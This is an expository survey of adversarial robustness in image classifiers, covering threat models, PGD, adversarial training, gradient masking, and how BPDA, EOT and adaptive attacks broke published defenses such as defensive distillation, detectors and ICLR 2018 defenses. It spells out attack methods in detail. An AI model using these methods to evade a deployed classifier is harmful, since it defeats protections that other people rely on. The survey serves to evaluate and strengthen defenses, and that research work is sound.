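# Early-stopped adversarial training and adaptive attacks as checks on claims of robustness

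## What does it mean to claim that a classifier is robust?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on deliberately altered ones. An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep returning the right label under such changes. A defense is any method of training or running a model that is meant to make it robust.

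Researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness since 2013, and much of the progress they reported was not real. Others discovered this by attacking individual defenses with methods designed for those defenses, and by rerunning adversarial training, the older standard method, more carefully than the researchers proposing newer methods had. To understand either check, readers need to know what a claim of robustness means and how it can be tested.

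Even early attacks made classifiers fail badly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a simple classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, the classifier got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, classified a color photograph by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

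### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is allowed to do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who is allowed to repaint the whole picture can always change the label.

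Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that the goal is any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. A malware author, for instance, gains only when a detector labels a malicious program harmless.

For images, the attacker's capability is nearly always defined by a limit on the size of the change, measured by a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes. The l-2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If only two values change, one by 0.3 and the other by −0.4, the l-infinity norm is 0.4 and the l-2 norm is 0.5. Epsilon, written ε, is the largest norm the threat model permits. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε at once, whereas an l-2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so a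 larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defense. A black-box attacker lacks that access, but may query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples against a similar model and hope that they fool the target too. Most defense papers claim white-box robustness, and Carlini and colleagues think they should. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep small, replaceable pieces of information secret, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, but not the method itself.

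Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The usual limit on the attacker is an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. The common alternative is an l-2 epsilon of 0.5.

Researchers limit the attacker to eight steps per pixel because this limit is precise and because such small changes should not alter what a picture shows. They don't think real attackers keep to it. Carlini and colleagues treat a model's success under this limit as necessary but far from sufficient for robustness. A model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that even this restricted problem remains "largely unsolved to this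 day".

### Robust accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of data points on which the classifier predicts the correct class for all perturbations in the allowed set. This is hard to compute because there are so many perturbations to check. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. Even if each could change only by a whole number from −8 to +8, the number of variants of one picture would have more than 3,700 digits. No shortcut is known, since computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

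Papers therefore use "robust accuracy" to mean the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Robust error is 100% minus that share. From here on, "robust accuracy" means this measured share, and "true robust accuracy" means the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, because an attacker is always allowed to leave the picture as it is. A model can be stable and still have low robust accuracy. If it answered "frog" to everything, it would give the same answer under any attack, but its robust accuracy would be 10%.

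In practice, making a classifier robust lowers its clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 98 CIFAR-10 models defended against perturbations within the 8/255 limit and found that they averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training. The top entry on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such models, was well above these averages in April 2026, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

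### How an attack finds its example

An attacker needs a quantity to push on. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the largest. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. With $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$, $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class $y$, and natural logarithms throughout,

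$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

A model with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Let its score be $2x_1 - x_2$, the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so that a positive score means A. The input (0.3, 0.2), which really is an A, scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. That is its margin, the distance by which the right answer wins. Under an l-infinity limit the attacker does the most damage by lowering the first input by ε and raising the second by ε:

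$$2(0.3-\varepsilon) - (0.2+\varepsilon) = 0.4 - 3\varepsilon.$$

The prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, |2| + |−1|, and Goodfellow and colleagues show that the same rule holds for any linear score. Under an l-2 limit, the most effective perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector and lowers the score by √5 ε, so the prediction does not flip until ε exceeds about 0.179.

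The same arithmetic explains why tiny changes to real pictures can be so harmful. If a linear score has 3,072 inputs and its weights have average size $m$, an attacker with an epsilon of 8/255 can shift the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 96$m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are roughly equal in size, random changes typically shift the score by only about 1.7$m$, so a model can withstand noise and still be very vulnerable to an attacker.

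Deep networks are not linear, and the best direction changes as the picture changes. The standard attack deals with this by taking many small steps. It is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

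Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ are the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Software computes it with the same backward pass used in training, but with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel. This suits the l-infinity limit, under which every pixel has its own allowance, so the attack can move all of them by the full step. (For an l-2 limit, the attack instead scales the whole gradient to unit length.) The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel moves. The projection $\Pi$ brings the picture back into the allowed region, which for l-infinity means clipping any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. Implementations also keep pixels within the valid range.

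The attack usually starts from a random point $x^0$ in the allowed region instead of the original picture. This keeps it from depending on the gradient at one point, and an attacker can rerun it from several starting points and keep the best result.

Suppose an attack on the two-input model uses ε = 0.15 and a step size of 0.1, and starts at the original input to keep the numbers simple. The loss rises when the first input falls and the second rises, so the signs are (−1, +1). The first step leads to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 0.1 and the loss has risen from 0.51 to 0.64. The second step would lead to (0.1, 0.4), but each input would then have moved by 0.2, which exceeds ε, so the projection moves the point back to (0.15, 0.35). There the score is −0.05, the loss is 0.72, and the model classifies the input as B. With ε = 0.13, the attack would have stopped at (0.17, 0.33), where the score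 is 0.01 and the model still classifies the input as A.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. It needs little compute and finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model with two classes, but it is a weak attack on deep networks.

### Adversarial training

If a program can produce adversarial examples quickly, a model can train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM and cut one MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a network could fit the narrow set of examples that a one-step attack produces without becoming robust to other attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw this at large values of epsilon, where their FGSM-trained networks showed no robustness against PGD.

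Their own method starts from a statement of what training should achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$. The outer part is choosing the weights that minimize the average loss under these worst changes. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only the zero change.

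Each step of adversarial training carries out the inner part of the formula, the attack, before the outer part, the weight update. The program draws a batch of labeled pictures and runs PGD on each one with the weights frozen. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 from a random start, with an epsilon of 8, both on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The program then computes the loss on the altered pictures under their correct labels, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates the weights once. For the next batch, it runs a new attack on the updated model. The seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to each update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

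Changing the weights also changes the worst case, so this procedure might not lower the min-max objective. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, implies that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst case gives a direction of improvement. But neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both points and rely on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

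They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, and the runs ended at many different places but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that PGD is in effect a "universal" attack among those that use only gradients, meaning that no other such attack would do significantly better and that a network that withstands PGD would withstand them all. They concluded that secure networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack their models.

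Their CIFAR-10 results were more modest than that language suggests. The network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their hardest attack, PGD with 20 steps, a level they called far from satisfactory. But the claim has largely held up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked a group of new defenses and could not overturn the claims of one of them, adversarial training. Two years later Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a released version of the CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, lowered this to 44.04%, and an improved PGD on the same cross-entropy loss lowered it to 44.75% by itself. So PGD with a fixed step size was not quite the strongest gradient attack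 available, but for this model the conjecture was off by only a few points.

### What a failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack is enough to show that a defense can be broken, but showing that it holds would require ruling out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can quickly verify an adversarial example by measuring the change and running the model. If an attack finds enough of them to push accuracy below the figure in a paper, the claim is refuted, provided the attack stayed within the paper's stated threat model. When an attack fails on a picture, either there is no adversarial example within the limit or the search missed one. Algebra settled which was true for the two-input model, so the failure at ε = 0.13 was conclusive, but a failed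 attack on a deep network almost never is.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same in all three tests, and the stronger attacks gave tighter upper bounds. A careful evaluation with several attacks counts a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it, because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different pictures.

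Recent results also depend on the attack used. MeanSparse, a 2024 defense that adds an operation to an already trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on RobustBench. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered its score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks it second. Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher score.

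Certified defenses give a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. They come with a proof, for each of a specific set of test inputs, that no change within epsilon can alter the label, so no future attack can lower the certified score. However, the proofs often work only for networks designed with them in mind, and the certified score can be well below the true robust accuracy. Occasionally the certified lower bound is close to the upper bound measured with attacks. Croce and Hein, for example, report an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and a measured one of 93.96%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified methods were at that time not competitive with adversarial training, and most papers have had to base their claims of robustness on failed attacks.

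An honest defense paper that argues this way can still mislead, for example if its attack was too weak. The paper then reports a loose upper bound on robust accuracy as if it were the actual value. The attack may have failed because of gradient masking, in which the model gives the attack no useful gradients although adversarial examples exist. Researchers can make this mistake even when they know about the danger. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them.

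The other possibility is that the baseline was too weak. The new method's robust accuracy may be correct, but if the adversarially trained model it is compared with was trained carelessly, the new idea gets credit for a gap that comes from that training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) made this case against most of the improvements then on record in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They used only early stopping, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already applied to adversarial validation error in 2014. A stronger attack may not expose a weak baseline, because it can lower both models' accuracy and leave the gap between them, so someone has to retrain the baseline to check it.

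## How can a failed attack be mistaken for a working defense?

A defense that makes gradients less useful to an attacker can cause PGD and other gradient-based attacks to fail, and researchers who test it only with such attacks will report robustness that does not exist. Several well-regarded defenses published between 2015 and 2018 turned out to work this way. Others seemed robust because their designers had tested them only with attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defense.

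### Defensive distillation

An early case is defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, added a constant, the temperature $T$, to the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Defensive distillation trains one network at a high softmax temperature, which makes its output probabilities more even. Those probabilities become the labels for a second network of the same design, trained at the same temperature. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one". At test time the temperature is set back to 1. The softer labels were expected to make the second network smoother, so that its output would change less when the input changed slightly.

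They tested this with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little loss of clean accuracy. The gradients also shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input.

A simpler explanation is that training at $T = 100$ divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once $T$ is set back to 1, these larger logits are no longer divided by 100. In a model with two classes, if the correct class leads by 5, the wrong class gets a probability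 of about 0.7%. If it leads by 500, the wrong class gets about $10^{-217}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so it cannot remove any adversarial examples.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ and making two minor changes to how it chose pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network.

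In the same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped FGSM, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not revive FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner admitted that they could not explain why. It mattered little, because they soon had stronger attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they replaced the loss on the probabilities with one on the logits themselves. For a targeted attack on class $t$, the attacker minimizes

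$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

which is the lead of the best other class over the target. The constant $\kappa$ sets how confidently the model must be wrong before the attack is satisfied. This loss does not vanish when the probabilities saturate. The new attacks succeeded on every image tested, under three different norms, though the changes had to be somewhat larger than for an ordinary network.

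They also repeated the original experiment on temperature. The old attack's success rate fell steadily as $T$ rose from 1 to 100, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new l-2 attack, temperature had no effect on how much a picture had to change before the network labeled it differently (correlation −0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attack less effective but left the network as vulnerable as before.

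Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their simplest example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. A tiny change to the picture almost never alters the answer, so the gradient is zero, yet adversarial examples built on a smoothed version of the classifier still fool the original. They showed that distillation has the same weakness. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on a distilled MNIST network. But when they ran it on a substitute model trained to imitate the network's answers, the resulting pictures fooled the distilled network at every temperature.

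### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked all ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed this. They considered an attacker who does not know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, and none withstood the attacker who knew everything.

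One detector worked by training an MNIST network to put adversarial examples in an extra class alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had built against the unprotected network. When they ran the same attack on the protected network, it succeeded every time, and the average l-2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Even without access to the trained network, examples built on a copy with different training data worked 98% of the time.

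Another team trained a separate network as the detector, so an attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with one additional class, whose logit was

$$G(x)_{N+1} = \left(D(x)+1\right)\cdot \max_j z_j(x).$$

Here $D(x)$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when it flags the picture, and $z_j(x)$ are the logits of the $N$ ordinary classes. The merged classifier chooses the additional class when $D(x)$ is positive and an ordinary class when it is negative. Any attack that makes it choose a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both networks, and an off-the-shelf attack did so for every image.

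Several detectors relied on features that had little to do with adversarial examples. One used principal components, the directions in which the training pictures vary, ordered from most to least variation. On MNIST, adversarial examples stood out in the last components because the attacks had slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST digits. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. Another detector used the network's last hidden layer to measure how closely a picture resembled the training pictures of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example looked *more* typical than the original 80% of the time.

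The most resistant detector ran the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off (dropout) and flagged any picture on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a merged classifier like the one above, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The attack fell short because the detector's score came from probabilities instead of logits and varied too much in size to be balanced against the other terms. They then drew several random versions of the network, added up the attack's loss over all of them, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had to be about five times larger than usual on CIFAR-10, though still invisible, and on MNIST people could begin to notice them. Carlini and Wagner call this the only detector that was "not completely broken", but if they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have concluded that it was much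 stronger than it was.

### Obfuscated gradients and how to get around them

By 2018 most defense papers included iterative attacks, and new defenses seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues found that many seemed robust because of obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that the design of a defense necessarily causes, rather than masking that a model learns in training. They describe three kinds and a way to get around each.

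Gradients are called shattered when they are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step with no usable derivative, or because the computation is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest. A tiny change in the pixel value usually leaves all of these digits the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

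The way around this is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Let $d$ be the step without a usable derivative and $f$ the rest of the model. The attacker finds a differentiable function $g$ that gives roughly the same output as $d$. The picture goes forward through the real model, including $d$, and only when computing the gradient does the attacker use the derivatives of $g$:

$$\nabla_x f(d(x)) \approx J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla f\big|_{d(x)}.$$

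$J_g(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Where $d$ barely changes the picture, as with JPEG compression, the attacker can use $g(x) = x$. Then $J_g$ is the identity matrix, and the attacker uses the gradient of $f$ at the processed picture as the gradient at the original.

Suppose a defense for the two-input model from the previous section, with score $2x_1 - x_2$, rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. At (0.3, 0.2), a tiny change to either input has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack that starts there never moves, whatever epsilon is. An attacker who ignores the rounding on the backward pass recovers the original signs, (−1, +1). With ε = 0.16, this attack reaches (0.14, 0.36), which the defense rounds to (0.1, 0.4). The score is then −0.2, and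 the model answers B. Rounding raised the epsilon needed to change the answer from about 0.133 to just over 0.15, but an ordinary gradient attack would have made the model look invulnerable.

An attack should use the approximation only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the step on the forward pass, they were attacking an altered model instead of the one in use, and the attack became far weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against another defense, PixelDefend.

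Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time. One such defense resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels on a side, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing the image at a random position. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. A gradient for one combination shows how to fool the model under that combination, but the next run will probably use a different one. When the designers attacked a small, fixed set of combinations, the model kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They wrote that an attack on a much larger set would be "computationally impossible".

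It was not necessary to attack every combination. With Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, the attacker aims at the average output over the random transformations $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample is enough:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

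Averaging gradients over random draws tends to cancel out what is peculiar to one draw and keep what works across draws. EOT reduced the accuracy of the resizing defense to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single step along one random gradient.

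Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from defenses that run a long loop before classifying. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image of a digit. To classify a picture, it searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image is closest to that picture, then classifies that image instead. An attacker who wants the gradient of the whole process has to work backward through every round of the search, multiplying many factors together. The product can be too small or too large to use, since fifty factors of 0.5 come to about $10^{-15}$ and fifty factors of 2 to about $10^{15}$.

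Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker writes the picture as $x = h(z)$, with a differentiable $h$ that produces only pictures the loop would leave alone, so that $d(h(z)) = h(z)$. The defended model then gives the same answer as $f(h(z))$, which the attacker can differentiate easily. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself. With $\ell$ as the attack's loss and $c$ as a constant that weighs it against the size of the change, the attacker solves

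$$\min_z\; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)).$$

This attack found an adversarial example for every image, and the average change was less than 1.5 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier. However, the result applies to an ideal version of the defense that always finds the closest digit. The real search is inexact, and it moved these examples far enough that they stopped working. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real version with BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time.

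### Nine defenses from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They tested the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two certified defenses and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They tested each defense on the same data and within the same limits as its designers' robustness claim. An epsilon of 0.031 is the usual 8/255. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, here in 1,000 classes.

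| Defense | Data and limit | Gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, l-2 | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, l-infinity 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
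| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l-2 | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | Usable | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.015 | Usable | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They chose the papers by a fixed rule rather than picking easy targets, so the results are evidence about the field as a whole, or at least about the defenses that passed peer review at one good conference that year.

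One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, may not belong on the list. It measures how a picture's neighbors are spread around it, and "Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. The paper did argue that the measure was hard to evade, since the paper's own attack on it had succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without targeting it. They built adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and at an epsilon of 0.015 the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

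Adversarial training had also been suggested as an addition to thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend, but the figures in the table leave it out. Adding it did not make these defenses work. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. This is well below what adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

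Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, which gave new CIFAR-10 defenses a specific figure to beat, from a method that was already a year old. The claims made for cascade adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation because it reuses adversarial examples from an earlier model, also held up. But they were modest, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same epsilon of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues add that adversarial training was hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that training against l-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

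### Five warning signs

Most of these failures were visible before anyone designed a new attack. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking, because they should not occur when attacks work properly.

The first symptom is that a one-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then continue, so if it does worse than FGSM, it has probably become stuck. A related symptom, according to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), is a large drop in accuracy when researchers switch to a stronger attack.

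Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones are also suspicious, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. In the thermometer paper, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on a different model left only 67%. Papernot and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2016 in an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.15. At an epsilon of 0.3, FGSM examples fooled the network 10.12% of the time when they were made on the network itself and 38.54% of the time when they were made on a substitute.

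Attacks with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else. Even an l-infinity epsilon of half the pixel range lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform gray. The model must then give them all the same answer, which is right for only 10% of pictures if there are ten equally common classes. In Defense-GAN's original evaluation, an unlimited attack fooled the strongest version of the defense less than 5% of the time.

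Another check is to try 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If one of them is an adversarial example and a gradient attack found none, the gradient misdirected the attack. As the earlier arithmetic showed, random changes are normally much less harmful than chosen ones, so the gradient attack should have done better.

Accuracy under attack should fall as epsilon grows. A larger allowed region contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, so accuracy that stays flat as epsilon rises sharply suggests that the attack is not using the added space.

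### When the warning signs are absent

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case of masking, but many researchers began to treat them as a test that a defense could pass. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for instance, presents several of them as "sanity checks" to show that its method does not rely on masking.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used the list like this, and they give Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, with the amount of noise learned during adversarial training. It shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 ImageNet classes with an epsilon of 2/255, both with and without the noise. Under ten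 steps of PGD, accuracy was 65.44% without noise and 70.26% with it, an apparent gain of almost five points. When they averaged 25 gradients per step with EOT, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, below that of the network without noise. Both the gain and the reversal were larger at 4/255, where accuracy under PGD was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with it, and the noisy network fell to 44.50% under EOT.

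In all 16 tested combinations of network, epsilon and type of noise, the noise helped against ordinary PGD and hurt once PGD used EOT. The five signs did not reveal this because the noise weakened PGD without stopping it. PGD still beat FGSM by several points, as it should. All five signs depend on an attack failing badly enough to give an impossible result. A defense that makes gradient attacks a few points worse can pass, and many papers report improvements of that size.

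Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list, but say even this may not catch everything. Label smoothing, a common training method that replaces a label such as "100% frog" with a slightly less certain one, can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) treats this as a new category because the gradients are not intentionally shattered, random or vanishing. The 2020 study of thirteen defenses found that few of them appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients alone. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) examines the attack's progress instead of its final score. It uses six automatic indicators, each of which points to a particular fault in the optimization and its fix.

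The repairs can also fail if researchers apply them carelessly. A 2019 defense, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), puts each picture through a random series of changes such as blurring, cropping and added noise. Its designers tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defense on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, since the original code was not public. The defense kept 52% accuracy under the BPDA attack, 36% when the attack ignored the transformations on the backward pass, and 25% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. BPDA was the weakest of the three attacks partly because each output pixel of the imitation networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce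 a crop that moves parts of the picture much further.

Standard EOT did even worse against a version of the defense that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned themselves, using only transformations with exact gradients. It lowered accuracy from 89% to 71%, while their improved attack lowered it to 6%. Standard EOT computes the loss separately for each random draw and averages the results, and the gradients differed so much between draws that a small sample gave a poor estimate. The new attack averages the logits first and then measures the gap between the best wrong class and the right one. It also changes how gradients pass back through the network and carries over part of each step into the next. Even so, it needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy leveled off.

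On CIFAR-10 the improved attack made less difference, lowering accuracy from the 34% left by standard EOT to 30%. BaRT's 30% was far below the 45% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for adversarial training. A year later, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) still described BaRT, based on its original results, as one of the best defenses available and more effective than adversarial training.

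## How is an adaptive attack built, and what did it do to thirteen defenses?

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the defenses had improved along with the testing, they attacked thirteen of them, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. All thirteen were much less robust than claimed, and most added no robustness to an ordinary model.

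In their case studies, Tramèr and colleagues describe four of the thirteen papers (Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, Error Correcting Codes and EMPIR) as having no adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" overstates how many had one. Most of the other designers did try, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to fit the new one.

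### How the thirteen were chosen and attacked

Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, because reviewers there had found the work sound. They also wanted each defense to illustrate a distinct idea, so when two rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one.

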